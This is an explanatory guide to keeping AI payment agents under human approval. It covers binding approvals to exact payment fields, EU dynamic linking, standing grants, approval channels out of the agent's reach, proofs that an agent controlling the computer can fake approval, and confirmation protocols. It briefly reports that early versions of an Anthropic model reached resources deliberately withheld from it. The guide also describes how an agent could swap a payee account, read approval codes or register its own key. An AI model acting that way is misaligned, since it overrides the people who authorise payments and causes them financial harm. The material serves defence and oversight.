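The clerk acted correctly in both columns. A firm that keeps an intent record could also catch the new account by checking it against that record, but binding works without one.

The gate should then treat the changed call as a new request, with its own card and a warning that the account has changed since the approval. Some mismatches will be harmless, such as a corrected typing error in the reference, and the clerk can deal with these in seconds. A change to an account number justifies an interruption whatever caused it.

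Kodathala and colleagues compared approval designs in scripted tests. When the approval referred only to the agent's run or session, changes made to the call after approval went through every time, while their own gate blocked them all. Typing in a one-time code from the user's phone to release the call also failed to stop a changed call, because an ordinary code doesn't depend on what it releases. They then audited existing agent frameworks. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could test for binding to the exact action, three passed, one passed partly and four failed. A firm that relies on a framework's built-in pause should therefore test it by changing a harmless field after the approval and checking that the call fails.

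Binding ensures that the payment matches what the clerk approved, even if the clerk made a mistake. If the clerk had missed the warnings and approved 9032, the gate would have sent the money there.

### What the proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues also checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol and can prove that none exist within a given model. In this model, the attacker is the whole agent, which chooses every call and every word of explanation, sees everything the gate returns and every signature, and can send the gate any message. The main result is that a payment runs only if the user has already approved it, and each approval leads to at most one payment. The invoice case requires this guarantee because it concerns where the money goes and does not depend on the agent following a fixed plan.

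The guarantee that the user approved the payment rests on three assumptions.

- The user decides from the fields on the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the user can register the first key for their account. Otherwise the agent could register a key of its own and approve its own calls. The researchers' gate requires a one-time enrolment link, which the user receives outside the agent's reach.
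- The page that asks the phone for a signature shows the card that belongs to that signature. A passkey signs a number and doesn't display what the number stands for, unlike the IBM device with its own screen.

The researchers removed the assumptions one at a time, and each time Tamarin found the attack they expected. The limit of one payment per approval holds without any of the three assumptions, and the result that the user's key signed the exact call needs only the second. If the clerk believes the agent's explanation and ignores the card, the signature will still match the payment exactly, but the clerk will have signed for something they didn't understand.

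The model also assumes that the gate and the phone are free of tampering and that nobody can find two calls with the same digest. It leaves out expiry times and one-time numbers because each approval in the model already has its own identifier, which serves the same purpose. A proof about the design doesn't rule out errors in the code. Kodathala and colleagues tested the code separately, and a firm that writes its own gate would have to do the same.

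### The rule that banks already follow

European banks have for years had to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to its exact amount and payee, which the law calls dynamic linking. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the bank must show the customer the amount and payee and generate an authentication code specific to both. The bank may accept the code only if it matches the amount and payee the customer agreed to, and any change to either makes it invalid. The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the customer's screen from tampering throughout.

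The law doesn't prescribe a technology. One-time passwords and digital signatures can both be used if they meet the security requirements, according to the preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). A six-digit code can comply, but only if the bank ties it to the specific payment. A code linked to a payment of €8,400 to the account ending 4471 is not valid for a payment to the account ending 9032, or for a payment of €8,401.

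The gate's digest covers every field, whereas dynamic linking leaves out the paying account, the date and the reference. Even its coverage of the payee is open to argument. *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, from the European Banking Authority (EBA, the EU's banking regulator), includes a question about whether a code could cover only a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. A gate has no reason to leave anything out, because its digest is the same length however much goes in. A partial account number would be as weak in the digest as on the card.

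When a customer approves payments as a batch, the code only has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Suppose a firm approves €8,400 for Harlow Print and €1,200 for Müller. If the two amounts were swapped, the total and the payees would stay the same, so the code would still match the batch under the rule's wording. The bank must protect the individual amounts by other means. A firm whose agent prepares batches should have its gate take the digest of every line, so that a swap invalidates the clerk's approval before the batch reaches the bank.

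The firm also needs its own binding because the bank's starts only when the bank receives the order. If the agent changed the account before then, the bank would link its code to €8,400 for the wrong account, 9032. The clerk would have one more chance to notice the error, in the bank's app.

### What the new payment regulation changes

The EU is replacing its payment law with a Payment Services Regulation. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026. The European Parliament has not yet voted. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the provisional date for the vote and late 2028 or 2029 as the expected start for most provisions.

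The agreed text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April keeps the dynamic linking rule, which requires banks to link a customer's approval of a remote payment to a specific amount and payee. The rule also applies when a licensed third-party service starts the payment from the customer's bank account, which is one way for an agent to pay.

The April text doesn't repeat the details, such as the rule that any change invalidates the code. It requires the European Banking Authority to draft new technical standards within a year of the regulation's entry into force. These will also define the exemptions, which may depend on the risk of fraud, the amount, how often a payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. The principle therefore remains, but nobody yet knows which payments by agents will need a linked approval. A firm that ties approval to every field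 in its own gate won't have to rebuild the gate when the standards arrive.

### One approval for several similar payments

Exact approval becomes tedious when a payment recurs. Suppose Harlow Print also prints a weekly flyer for about €1,100. The firm's €1,000 threshold then produces a nearly identical card every week. Many approval screens offer a shortcut such as "allow similar", which creates a standing grant, an approval that covers future calls within limits. If the agent or a language model decides what counts as similar, the grant is as loose as tool approval.

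In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the gate builds the grant from the call on the card. The phone signs the grant's own digest together with the approval, so the agent can't widen the grant later. Every field keeps its approved value unless the grant explicitly frees it, and each freed field has a limit. Only amounts and free text can be freed, never recipients, accounts, file locations or web addresses. Such a grant for the weekly flyer might look like this:

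| Field | In the grant |
|---|---|
| Payee and account | Fixed: Harlow Print, the full number ending 4471 |
| Paying account and currency | Fixed: the firm's main account, euros |
| Amount | Free, up to €1,200 |
| Reference | Free, but it must be the number of an open flyer invoice |
| Number of uses | 4 |
| Total | €4,600 |
| Expiry | 30 days |

With at most N uses of up to A each and a total limit of C, the agent can't spend more than the smaller of N × A and C. Here the maximum is the total limit of €4,600, since four payments of €1,200 would come to €4,800. Fixing the account matters more than calculating this maximum, because the worst outcome is then that the firm overpays a supplier it knows and asks for a refund. If the grant didn't fix the account, the same €4,600 could go to a stranger.

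The payment reference should have its own limit, even though it moves no money. The Tamarin result for grants doesn't cover text that a grant leaves unrestricted. That text can carry hostile instructions to the recipient's software, as the two-cent transfer to the bank's customer did, or private data to the recipient. Requiring the reference to be the number of an open invoice prevents both.

The number of uses should match the number of payments the clerk expects before the grant expires, because each extra use increases the damage from a careless approval. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, grants cut the success rate of attempts to divert a repeated request from 20% to zero when the approver read the cards but sometimes missed a changed recipient. They raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver approved 30% of cards unread, because one careless approval also covered the later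 uses. These percentages depend on assumptions about how approvers behave, but they suggest keeping the number of uses small until a firm knows how carefully its approvers read.

The saving is also modest. If five such grants, each used four times, replaced 20 of the firm's 87 monthly prompts, the clerk would see 15 fewer prompts and, at two minutes each, save half an hour a month. That is worthwhile for payments that are truly alike, but it doesn't justify a grant for every supplier.

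A grant should replace only the tap, and the gate's other checks, including the one for duplicate invoices, should keep running. By default, the researchers' gate requires a fresh approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, and no grant can override this limit. Their grants also end with the agent's session, which is safer than lasting 30 days but doesn't work for a weekly bill. Their gate can offer a grant on the card for a first-time recipient, when the clerk knows least about the account. A payment gate should probably be stricter and wait to offer one until the supplier has confirmed that the first payment arrived.

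The new regulation has a legal counterpart to the standing grant. Under the April text, a bank may skip authentication for recurring transfers that the payee requests if the payer authenticated the original agreement and the agreement sets out the frequency and amounts, including when the amounts can vary. Payments for Harlow Print's weekly flyer could qualify if the firm and the printer set up such an agreement with the bank.

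According to Berryman's *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026), which examines the Council's October position, an agent's ordinary purchases can't use the similar exemption for merchant-initiated payments. That exemption covers only payments made without any involvement by the payer, and a customer who asks an agent to buy something is involved. The customer can still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself. A grant in the firm's own gate can therefore spare the clerk an approval card, but it doesn't remove the bank's duty to ask for its own approval.

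## Choosing a channel the agent cannot reach

Tying an approval to one exact payment protects the clerk only if the agent can't give that approval, which depends on the channel used for it. Banks faced the same problem about twenty years ago, when criminals took control of the computers customers used for online banking.

### From paper codes to a second screen

Many European banks began by mailing customers a printed list of one-time codes. A customer logged in with a password and typed a code from the list to release each transfer, so a stolen password was not enough to move money. Criminals responded with fake bank websites that collected the password and a few unused codes. Some banks then numbered the codes and asked for a particular one each time, which made a handful of stolen codes much less useful.

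The numbered lists failed once malicious software could run inside the customer's browser. The customer entered a transfer to their landlord, the software sent the bank an order to pay someone else, and the page still showed the landlord. The customer then typed the code the bank asked for, believing it released the rent. The password, the computer and the code were all genuine, so the bank had no reason to refuse. The bank had printed the code weeks earlier, so the code could not depend on where the money was going.

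Banks replaced the lists with codes calculated for a single transfer and shown somewhere other than the PC. Some sent the code by text message with the amount and the destination account. Others gave customers a hand-held reader with its own display, which used the bank card to calculate a code from the details of the transfer. The customer compared those details with the bill and typed the code only if they matched. IBM's USB device dates from the same period, and the European rule on dynamic linking came later.

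Text messages proved the weaker replacement. Criminals infected phones as well as PCs, and persuaded phone companies to move customers' numbers to new SIM cards so that the codes went to them. Many banks have since moved customers to the bank's own app.

An AI agent working in the clerk's browser has much the same access as that malicious software. It reads the pages, fills in the forms and can often open the mailbox. But the clerk installed the agent and wants it to have this access, so the firm can't solve the problem by cleaning the computer.

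### What makes a channel separate

A channel is separate from the agent only if the agent can neither read messages on it nor reply to them. Otherwise the agent could approve its own action, either by reading a confirmation code and typing it in or by pressing an "Approve" button, which it can do without reading the message.

Whether a channel is out of the agent's reach depends on what the agent can access, not on the type of channel. Kodathala and colleagues define the agent's reach as its memory, every tool it can use, every output it reads, its chat with the user, the computer it runs on and any password or key stored there. A passkey on that computer is therefore within reach, while one on a phone the agent can't operate is not, although both would count as "something you have" for login.

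A channel that passes the check in one office can therefore fail it in another. If the clerk receives approval codes by text message, the channel is separate only until someone links the phone to the clerk's laptop so that messages also appear there, which may happen months after the firm checked the set-up. A firm should repeat the check whenever it gives the agent a new tool or links another device to the computer the agent uses.

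NIST, the US standards agency, has a similar rule for logging in to online services. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025; authentication volume SP 800-63B-4) accept a second channel that ends on the same device as the first, provided the device doesn't pass information between them without the user taking part. An agent that can see the whole screen breaks that condition. The guidelines cover logins, not payments, so a method that meets them may still be unsuitable for approving a transfer.

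### Why clever software on the same computer is not enough

Researchers have proved that no procedure on the clerk's own computer, such as a secret phrase or a puzzle, can replace a separate channel if the agent controls the computer and every message passes through it.

*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) models a network made up of a person, the person's computer, a distant server and a trusted device. The attacker controls the computer. The person can read, type, compare messages and make up random values, but can't do encryption in their head. The paper shows, for every possible set of links between the four, whether any procedure could let the person and the server communicate securely. No procedure can if the person starts with no secret shared with the server and has no link to the trusted device.

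Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, a paper from Cornell Tech and Yale, adapted the argument to AI agents. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning an approval that the agent can't take over. Such a procedure has to meet two conditions. The service must accept an action that the person has approved, and it must never accept one that the person has not. The proof that no procedure can meet both conditions through a computer the agent controls goes roughly like this, with the clerk and the bank as the example:

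1. Suppose there is a procedure that works whenever the clerk really approves a payment.
2. The clerk's part in it amounts to a set of instructions, such as "if this request appears and you agree, reply in this way". The clerk has no secret that the agent lacks, so the agent can follow the same instructions.
3. When the bank's request arrives, the agent doesn't show it to the clerk. It gives the request to its own imitation of the clerk, which agrees, and sends the reply to the bank.
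4. The bank receives exactly the messages it would have received from the real clerk. It has to accept them, because the procedure works whenever the clerk approves.
5. The payment goes through, although the clerk has never seen it.

The only fact the proof uses about the procedure is that it works, so the proof also covers procedures that nobody has invented yet. Its main assumption is that the agent controls everything on the computer, including the screen and the keyboard. Many agents control much less, which matters when a firm decides whether it needs a second device.

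A password that only the clerk knows doesn't get round the proof, because the clerk has to type it into the computer, and from then on the agent has it too. Basin and colleagues show that shared secrets can work if the person uses each one only once. In practice, people would read such secrets from a sheet of paper, which would then be the trusted device.

Paper can be enough on its own if the codes depend on what the person chooses. In an internet voting scheme that Basin and colleagues analyse, each voter receives, by a secure route, a sheet with a different code for each candidate, and types the code for the one they want. The code doesn't reveal the candidate to the computer, and the computer has none of the other codes, so it can't change the vote. With the banks' lists, the same code would release a payment to anyone. No bank could print a code for every possible account and amount,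 so payments need a device that can calculate the codes.

### What the trusted device has to do

One procedure that Basin and colleagues verified needs only a small device with a display. The user types a message into the untrusted computer, which passes it to the device. The device displays the message and a code that it calculates from the message and a key it shares with the server. If the message is right, the user types the code into the computer, which sends the message and the code to the server.

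The computer sees everything but can't alter the message, because the code would no longer match and the computer doesn't have the key to calculate a new one. Hand-held bank readers work on much the same principle. The procedure ensures that the bank receives the payment the clerk checked, but it doesn't keep the payment secret from the agent. For that, the clerk would have to type the payment into the device.

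Breckenridge and colleagues worked out exactly when a trusted device makes secure approval possible. It has to meet both of these conditions:

- **Between the device and the person.** Either the device can show the person something the agent can't read, or the person can tell the device something the agent can't fake.
- **Between the device and the service.** Either the service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't fake.

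Even an excellent device in the clerk's hand achieves little if the bank can't distinguish it from one the agent has set up. Some devices solve this with attestation, a signed statement, traceable to the manufacturer, that genuine hardware created the key.

The clerk has to see the payment on the device with the approval button, because pressing the button shows that the clerk approved something but not which payment they meant to approve. If only the computer displays the payment, an agent in control of the computer can show the clerk one payment and send another to the device for approval.

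A USB security key with no display therefore fails the test, even though it is one of the best tools for logging in. NIST recognises the standard behind such keys as resistant to phishing because the key's response is valid only for the genuine website. That protects a login, which only has to confirm who is there. A person approving a payment also needs to see what they are agreeing to, and the key can't show them.

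### Eight channels compared

The table applies the independence test to the channels a firm is most likely to consider. "Tied to the payment" means the approval becomes invalid if the payment changes.

| Channel | What the clerk sees | Tied to the payment? | When the agent's access defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the agent's chat | Whatever the agent writes | No | Always, because the agent works in the same channel |
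| Emailed code | A code, sometimes with the payment | Only if the sender calculates the code for that payment | The agent can open the mailbox, or a browser that is logged in to it |
| Text message | A code, sometimes with the payment | Only if the sender calculates the code for that payment | The agent can operate the phone, or the messages also appear on its computer |
| Authenticator code | Six digits and no payment | No | The agent controls the page where the clerk types the code, or saw the secret at set-up |
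| Push notification | Often the payment, if the service includes it | Depends on the app | The agent can operate the phone, or can use a weaker fallback method |
| Passkey on a phone | The gate's action card | Yes, if the phone signs the payment's digest | The agent can operate the phone, or the key also exists on its computer |
| Hardware device with a display | The payment, on the device itself | Yes, if the device signs what it displays | Mail, browser and phone access don't reach it |
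| Call to a known number | Nothing, but the clerk hears the details | Only if the caller can release just that payment | The agent can make or answer calls on that phone |

**Chat.** A reply in the chat can correct the agent's echo but should never release a payment.

**Email.** Breckenridge and colleagues found that codes sent to a mailbox the agent could open did not guarantee that a person had approved. Circle, the company whose agent wallet they tested, now warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to that mailbox and tells them to enter the code themselves. The researchers consider the warning sensible but note that it leaves users responsible for keeping the agent away from the codes. This is hard for a firm that pays invoices, because many invoices arrive by email and the agent needs to read them.

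NIST prohibits email as a channel for this kind of authentication because a password alone may open the mailbox and other people may intercept or reroute the messages. These reasons are unrelated to agents.

NIST still allows codes sent by text message or automated phone call, but this is the only method it classes as restricted. An organisation that uses it must offer an alternative, tell users about the risks and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable. NIST also recommends checking for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM card, before sending a code.

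According to NIST's *Change Log*, the current version drops an earlier ban on internet phone numbers. That may be reasonable for ordinary logins, but a firm with a payment agent should keep the ban, because a message to such a number can arrive in a browser tab or desktop app, where the agent may be able to read it.

If the agent can't reach the phone, a text message that gives the payee and amount, with a code that works only for that payee and amount, is far better than a code alone. But Breckenridge and colleagues rate text messages as insufficient, because the sender's name is easy to fake and an agent may have access to the messaging app.

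**Authenticator codes.** An authenticator app shares a secret with the service, and both calculate the same short code from that secret and the time. The code doesn't depend on the payment, so if the clerk types it into a page the agent controls, the agent can use it to release any payment it submits before the code expires. During set-up, the service usually displays the secret as a QR code on the computer screen, so the clerk should do this step on a computer the agent doesn't use.

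**Push notifications.** Many services used to show one number on the computer and another on the phone and ask the user whether they matched. NIST guidelines no longer accept this because users may approve without comparing, especially when an attacker sends repeated requests. The guidelines now require the user to transfer a code from one device to the other, for example by typing or scanning it. Choosing the code from a short list doesn't count.

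Copying a code between the phone and the computer shows that the person with the phone is also using the computer. It doesn't show that they have read the payment details, so the phone still has to display the payee, the full account number and the amount.

Push apps can also differ in ways users don't see. Software that operates a phone can simulate a tap on the screen, but it can't simulate a fingerprint, because the sensor passes its reading straight to secure hardware. Many apps also let users fall back on a text message or a typed code. Unless the firm switches these fallbacks off, the channel is only as secure as the weakest one.

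The gate built by Kodathala and colleagues uses **passkeys on a phone** as its channel. The card goes straight to the phone, and the agent gets only a reference number and the result.

Copying passkeys between devices can undermine this. Many people let a cloud service copy their passkeys to all their devices, and NIST excludes such keys from its highest level of assurance. If the service copies the clerk's passkey to the laptop where the agent works, the phone is no longer the only device that can approve. The laptop will normally still ask for a fingerprint or a PIN, but the firm then depends on that prompt instead of a separate device. The firm should require a passkey that can't leave the phone.

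**Hardware devices.** Apart from their own phone app, Breckenridge and colleagues found only three standalone options that meet their strictest standard. One is the Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad that banks and companies issue to their customers. The others are cryptocurrency wallets, the Ledger Nano X and the larger Ledger Flex and Stax, which would need a purpose-built app to do this job. For now, a firm that wants such a device for ordinary bank transfers may have to take whatever its bank issues.

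**Calls.** Staff can use a phone call to approve a payment as well as to confirm a supplier's account. A colleague who controls the release of large payments calls the clerk on a stored number. As the supplier does in the other call, the clerk reads out the details, in this case the payee, the full account number and the amount from the original order. The colleague compares them with the pending payment.

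It is safer for the clerk to ring back on the number in the firm's directory than to rely on recognising a voice, since software can now imitate one. NIST doesn't allow automated voice recognition for checking identity either. Ringing back takes several minutes, so it suits the largest payments and days when the normal method isn't working.

### How far a phone can be trusted

A phone is the most practical choice for most firms, but it also runs other people's software, sometimes including agents. Breckenridge and colleagues built an app called Countersign to test whether an ordinary phone can meet their conditions.

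During setup, the phone gives the service evidence that the app is genuine and that the signing key is in secure hardware. For each approval, the app displays the exact text, asks for a fingerprint or face scan, and signs the text. On Android, the app also prevents other apps from drawing over the approval screen and checks that nothing covers it. iOS doesn't let apps draw over each other.

An app developer can't close every gap. Apple's evidence doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the phone's operating system. On Android, the app requests fresh evidence for every approval, but this can miss tampering that happened after the phone was last switched on. Restarting the phone regularly would help a little.

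Google used to offer a stronger option, Android Protected Confirmation. Secure hardware drew the prompt itself and signed the message together with a record of what it had displayed, so the user didn't have to trust the rest of the phone. Google dropped the feature because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. The researchers want phone makers to bring back something similar.

A firm has more control over how it sets up and uses a phone than over the phone's operating system. It can keep agents off the phone used for approvals, turn off features that show the phone's screen or messages on a laptop, and give the phone's cloud account a password that the agent's computer doesn't store. A cheap phone used only for approvals would make all three steps easier.

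### Does a second device add anything?

Measurements and theory seem to conflict on whether secure approval needs a second device. Kodathala and colleagues compared their phone approval with the same action card displayed by trusted software on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The two gave identical results in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver, and in every test based on the AgentDojo benchmark. The other three combinations differed only because the phone version offered standing grants. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that secure approval is impossible without a trusted party beyond the agent's control.

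The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the computer. In the experiments, the attacker controlled the agent but never the display, so the card on the computer was as trustworthy as the card on the phone. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge this and report the finding as a negative result. In the proof, the agent also controls the display, so a card shown there cannot be trusted.

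The theory also doesn't require a separate device. Breckenridge and colleagues accept secure hardware attached to the same computer as a trusted party, provided the agent can't control it. A display protected from the agent in this way would meet the requirements of both papers. A firm needs to know whether an agent that has gone wrong could also take control of the screen on which the clerk approves payments.

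An agent that runs on a vendor's servers and can only send calls to the gate cannot draw on the clerk's screen. An agent that runs commands on the clerk's laptop, or operates its browser, is much closer to the situation in the proof. Software restrictions on such an agent may not hold. Breckenridge and colleagues report that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, got access to resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

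A signature from a second device, such as the clerk's phone, also lets an auditor or a bank check later that the clerk's key approved this exact payment, a benefit the attack tests couldn't measure. A click on the agent's computer leaves only a log entry. The signature is stronger evidence if nobody can copy the key out of the device. Otherwise a clerk who is tired of approving payments could give the agent a copy, and nobody could tell afterwards which of them had approved. Breckenridge and colleagues call protection against this "strong" and find that a Ledger wallet can have it, but not if the key comes from the owner's recovery phrase, because the owner can enter that phrase elsewhere.

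If picking up the phone adds ten seconds to each of the 87 monthly prompts at a firm like Harlow Print's customer, the clerk loses about 15 minutes a month. That seems worthwhile wherever the agent works on the clerk's own computer. For an agent confined to a vendor's servers, a trusted card on the laptop is probably enough for routine payments, and the firm could reserve the phone for large ones.

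The order in which a firm adds protections matters more than the device. A phone that shows only "Approve payment?" is worse than a laptop that shows the full account number and limits the approval to that payment. Nobody has tested whether people read more carefully on a separate device. They might take a phone prompt more seriously, or they might approve it without thinking while doing something else.

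### Enrolling the device

An agent with its own registered key could approve its own calls, so registering a key needs at least as much protection as the payments do. A firm could take the following steps, which use NIST's rules for adding a device to an account where those rules fit.

1. Register the clerk's phone before the agent gets access to the clerk's computer. If the agent is already there, use a computer it has never used, with an administrator present.
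2. Link the phone to the account with a random code that works once and expires within ten minutes. The clerk types or scans it. NIST forbids sending this code by email.
3. Have the gate check the phone's attestation, if it provides one, and record the key, the date and the person who authorised the registration.
4. Notify the clerk and a colleague by a route that played no part in the registration, such as a letter or a call.
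5. Register a spare device for the same clerk and lock it away.
6. Approve a small test payment on each device, to confirm that the gate has the right keys.

After that, the gate should accept a new device only if the clerk approves it on an existing one. NIST's conditions for adding a device are somewhat looser and depend on the strength of the user's existing login. A login on the agent's computer should not be enough here, because the agent may also have access to it.

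The gate should treat a change to the clerk's registered phone number the same way, and NIST classes this as adding a new device. The administrator's account needs the same protection, and no agent should have access to it, because anyone who can use it can register devices for everybody else.

### Lost phones and recovery

If the clerk loses the phone, the gate should immediately stop accepting its key. NIST requires services to be able to do this as soon as a user reports a loss. The firm should also cancel any approvals that have not yet run and any standing grants signed on that phone, because nobody can be sure exactly when the phone went missing. Until the clerk has the spare device, another approver can handle the four or so prompts a day.

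If the spare is gone as well, the clerk has to recover access. NIST recognises four general methods: codes that the user saved earlier, codes that the service issues when needed, help from a contact chosen in advance, and a new identity check. Not all of them are safe for a firm with a payment agent. NIST's ban on email doesn't apply to recovery codes, so a service that follows the guidelines can still send one to the clerk's mailbox. An agent that reads the mailbox could then use the code to register a new device, even though it couldn't have approved a payment on the old one. Saved codes are just as risky if the clerk keeps them in a file on the agent's computer, but a printed copy in the firm's safe is fine.

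Breckenridge and colleagues left recovery out of Countersign's first version. They note that any recovery has to repeat something like the original enrolment, because the user can't get at the key inside the phone. A firm can do this most simply in person, with an administrator who knows the clerk.

A waiting period makes a false recovery easier to catch. For example, the gate might block a newly recovered device from approving payments to new or changed accounts for the first 24 hours and notify every other approver. A colleague would then have a day to find out if the clerk did not ask for the recovery. The wait would delay only a payment or two, since the firm makes about 26 such payments a month.

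A consumer has no administrator and usually no colleague to ask for help, so their best preparation is to register two devices at the start and keep a printed recovery code at home, where the agent can't photograph or read it. If both devices are lost, the bank will have to check the customer's identity again. Doing this at a branch is inconvenient, but the agent can't do it for the customer.

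## Protocols that carry a confirmation

The agent, the clerk's phone and the bank usually run software from different companies, so they need an agreed set of messages for requesting and returning an approval. The agent often has to carry some of these messages, but the protocol must still show the clerk the full account number and return an approval that works only for that account.

Several of the candidate protocols are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, so a firm should check a draft's status before building on it.

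### CHEQ keeps the approval away from the model

Rosenberg and colleagues designed CHEQ so that neither the confirmation question nor the answer depends on the language model. If the firm's bank supported CHEQ, the brochure payment would work as follows.

1. The agent sends the bank a payment request for Harlow Print, €8,400 and the account ending 4471.
2. The bank recognises from the request's credentials that it came from an agent, and the bank's rules require a person to confirm it. The bank answers "202 Accepted", a standard web reply meaning that it has received the request but not yet completed it. The reply contains three web addresses: one for the confirmation server, one for the pending payment and one for the result.
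3. The agent keeps the address of the result and passes the other two to the clerk's browser, which opens the confirmation server.
4. The clerk logs in. The confirmation server fetches the payment details directly from the bank, which has signed them, and displays them.
5. The clerk approves. The confirmation server adds its own signature and sends the signed object straight to the bank.
6. The bank pays. The agent, which has been checking the result address, learns the outcome.

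If the agent had sent 9032 in step 1, the clerk would see 9032 in step 4, because the display comes from the bank's record of the request.

CHEQ relies on the clerk's login and doesn't check that a human is at the keyboard, so an agent operating a browser where the clerk is already logged in could press the button itself. The agent also delivers the address of the confirmation page, so it could send the clerk to a fake page that tricks them into typing a password. The fake page could not approve anything, because the bank accepts only a signature from a server it trusts. Requiring a passkey on the clerk's phone for every confirmation would solve both problems.

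The confirmation server can belong to the bank or to an independent company. Rosenberg and colleagues expect some users to want one trusted provider that confirms actions across all their services and keeps a single record of them. That would be convenient for a firm with several banks, but whoever controlled the server could approve payments at all of them.

In another version, the agent never learns the account numbers. Its tool, "transfer funds", takes no payee, account or amount, so the pale line in the tampered invoice has no field to change. The bank replies with links to its own site, where the clerk enters the details. Because the clerk does most of the work, this suits someone who pays a few bills a month better than a firm with 400 payments.

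CHEQ can also work by voice, with a gateway that reads the details aloud and passes on the spoken answer. The draft allows this gateway to be part of the agent's own system, where the agent could tamper with the approval. A bank that offers voice confirmation should call the clerk itself.

No IETF working group adopted CHEQ. Rosenberg and colleagues last revised it in October 2025, and it expired in April 2026. The July 2025 version had not settled the signature format, so two companies could not have built compatible systems from it. CHEQ's pattern is still useful, and the gate Kodathala and colleagues built follows it.

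### Approval through OAuth

Banks that prefer finished standards can combine two extensions of OAuth, the standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an online service without sharing a password. An OAuth authorization server issues the program a token, which the program presents with each request. An ordinary token might permit "payments from the main account" for an hour, so it would cover a payment to 9032 as well as one to 4471.

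Rich authorization requests, a 2023 extension, replace a general permission with a structured description of one operation. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), from 2021, lets the authorization server ask the user for approval on a separate device. Kodathala and colleagues list the combination of the two among earlier designs that tied a separate approval to an action's details.

1. The agent tells the bank's authorization server which customer it is acting for and describes the payment in fixed fields, including the full account number.
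2. The server returns a reference number and sends a request to the clerk's banking app.
3. The app displays the fields, and the clerk approves.
4. The agent asks for the result, using the reference number, and receives a token limited to that payment.
5. The agent sends the payment with the token. The bank compares the two and pays if they match.

The bank has to build the display from the fields. CIBA also lets the requesting program supply a short message for the user's screen, and if the app showed only that message, the clerk would be approving the agent's description again. The bank also has to reject a second use of the token, or the agent could pay the same invoice twice.

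*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a July draft hosted by the IETF (2026), recommends CIBA for agents. Many agent frameworks stop and ask "Shall I go ahead?" in the chat, but under the draft, the agent must not treat the answer alone as authorization. The clerk's "yes" should lead to a request to the authorization server, for example through CIBA, and that server decides whether to grant authorization.

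CIBA was designed for programs that ask for permission before they start, but an agent may find out only halfway through a task that a step needs approval. The draft acknowledges that CIBA doesn't fit this case well. At an IETF meeting in June 2026, participants debated whether such late approvals belong in OAuth or in the application. The draft has got further than CHEQ. The IETF's working group on the identity of software services adopted it, and in September a successor under the group's name replaced it.

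### When the bank asks the question

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) avoids the timing problem by letting the bank start the approval when a payment reaches it. Rosomakho, who works at Zscaler, also worked on the Kasselman draft.

1. The agent sends the payment with its ordinary token.
2. The bank refuses for now and returns a challenge, a signed description of the payment with an expiry time and a unique transaction number.
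3. The agent passes the challenge to the clerk's app, which checks the bank's signature.
4. The app sends the challenge to the authorization server, which works out who has to approve and asks that person.
5. After the approval, the server issues a token with the same transaction number, and the app gives it to the agent.
6. The agent repeats the payment with the token. The bank checks that the two match and pays.

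The agent may carry the challenge but must not change it or replace it with its own description. The app and the server must not base the decision on any explanation the agent adds. The approver does not have to be the person who gave the agent the task, so a bank could send the clerk's payments above €5,000 to the finance manager for approval.

The draft's example describes a £5,000 payment by its amount, currency, paying account and payee's name, but omits the payee's account number. If a bank displayed and compared only those fields, a payment labelled "Harlow Print" would match whether the money went to account 4471 or account 9032. The draft allows the bank to include the full account number, and a firm connecting an agent should check that its bank does.

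The example's challenge also expires after five minutes. That is long enough if the clerk is at their desk, but an invoice that arrives during lunch would need a new challenge. A bank could set a longer limit for the approval and keep the token's lifetime short.

This was an individual proposal from Rosomakho to the IETF's OAuth group, so no bank is likely to support it yet. The 3 May 2026 version expired on 4 November.

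### Forms and links in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a client on the agent's side calls tools provided by servers. If a server needs something from the user during a call, it can send a request called an elicitation, which has two modes.

In form mode, the server sends a message and a list of fields, and the client shows the user a form. The client then repeats the original call with the user's answers attached. The fields can hold only simple values, such as a date or a choice from a list. These are enough for an echo, such as the question "Which Harlow Print invoice do you want to pay?" with the brochures and the catalogues as options.

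In URL mode, the server sends a web address instead. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the July version of the specification, requires the client to show the user the full address and get their consent before opening it. The client must also open the page in a way that prevents the client and the model from reading the page or what the user types. For the brochure payment, the page would belong to the payment service and show the payee, account and amount.

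Barbettini and Dawson proposed URL mode so that payments and passwords would bypass the client, because everything in a form passes through it. The specification now forbids form mode for passwords, access keys and payment credentials, and requires URL mode for them. It also describes URL mode as essential for payment processing. But the strict ban covers only secrets, so a developer could ask "Approve this payment?" in a form without clearly breaking the rule, and the answer would come back through the agent's own software.

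Kodathala and colleagues tested only form mode. Two very different payments produced identical form requests, and both went through after the user accepted. Agent Client Protocol (2026), a similar standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them in, adopted the same division in July.

URL mode leaves the payment service with several duties of its own.

- **Wait for the real approval.** When the client reports "accept", the clerk has only agreed to open the page. The service must look up in its own records whether the clerk then approved the payment.
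- **Check who opened the page.** The service must confirm that this is the same user who started the request. Otherwise an attacker could send the link to somebody else and use that person's approval.
- **Never send a link that is already logged in.** Anyone holding such a link, including the agent, could use it to act as the clerk.
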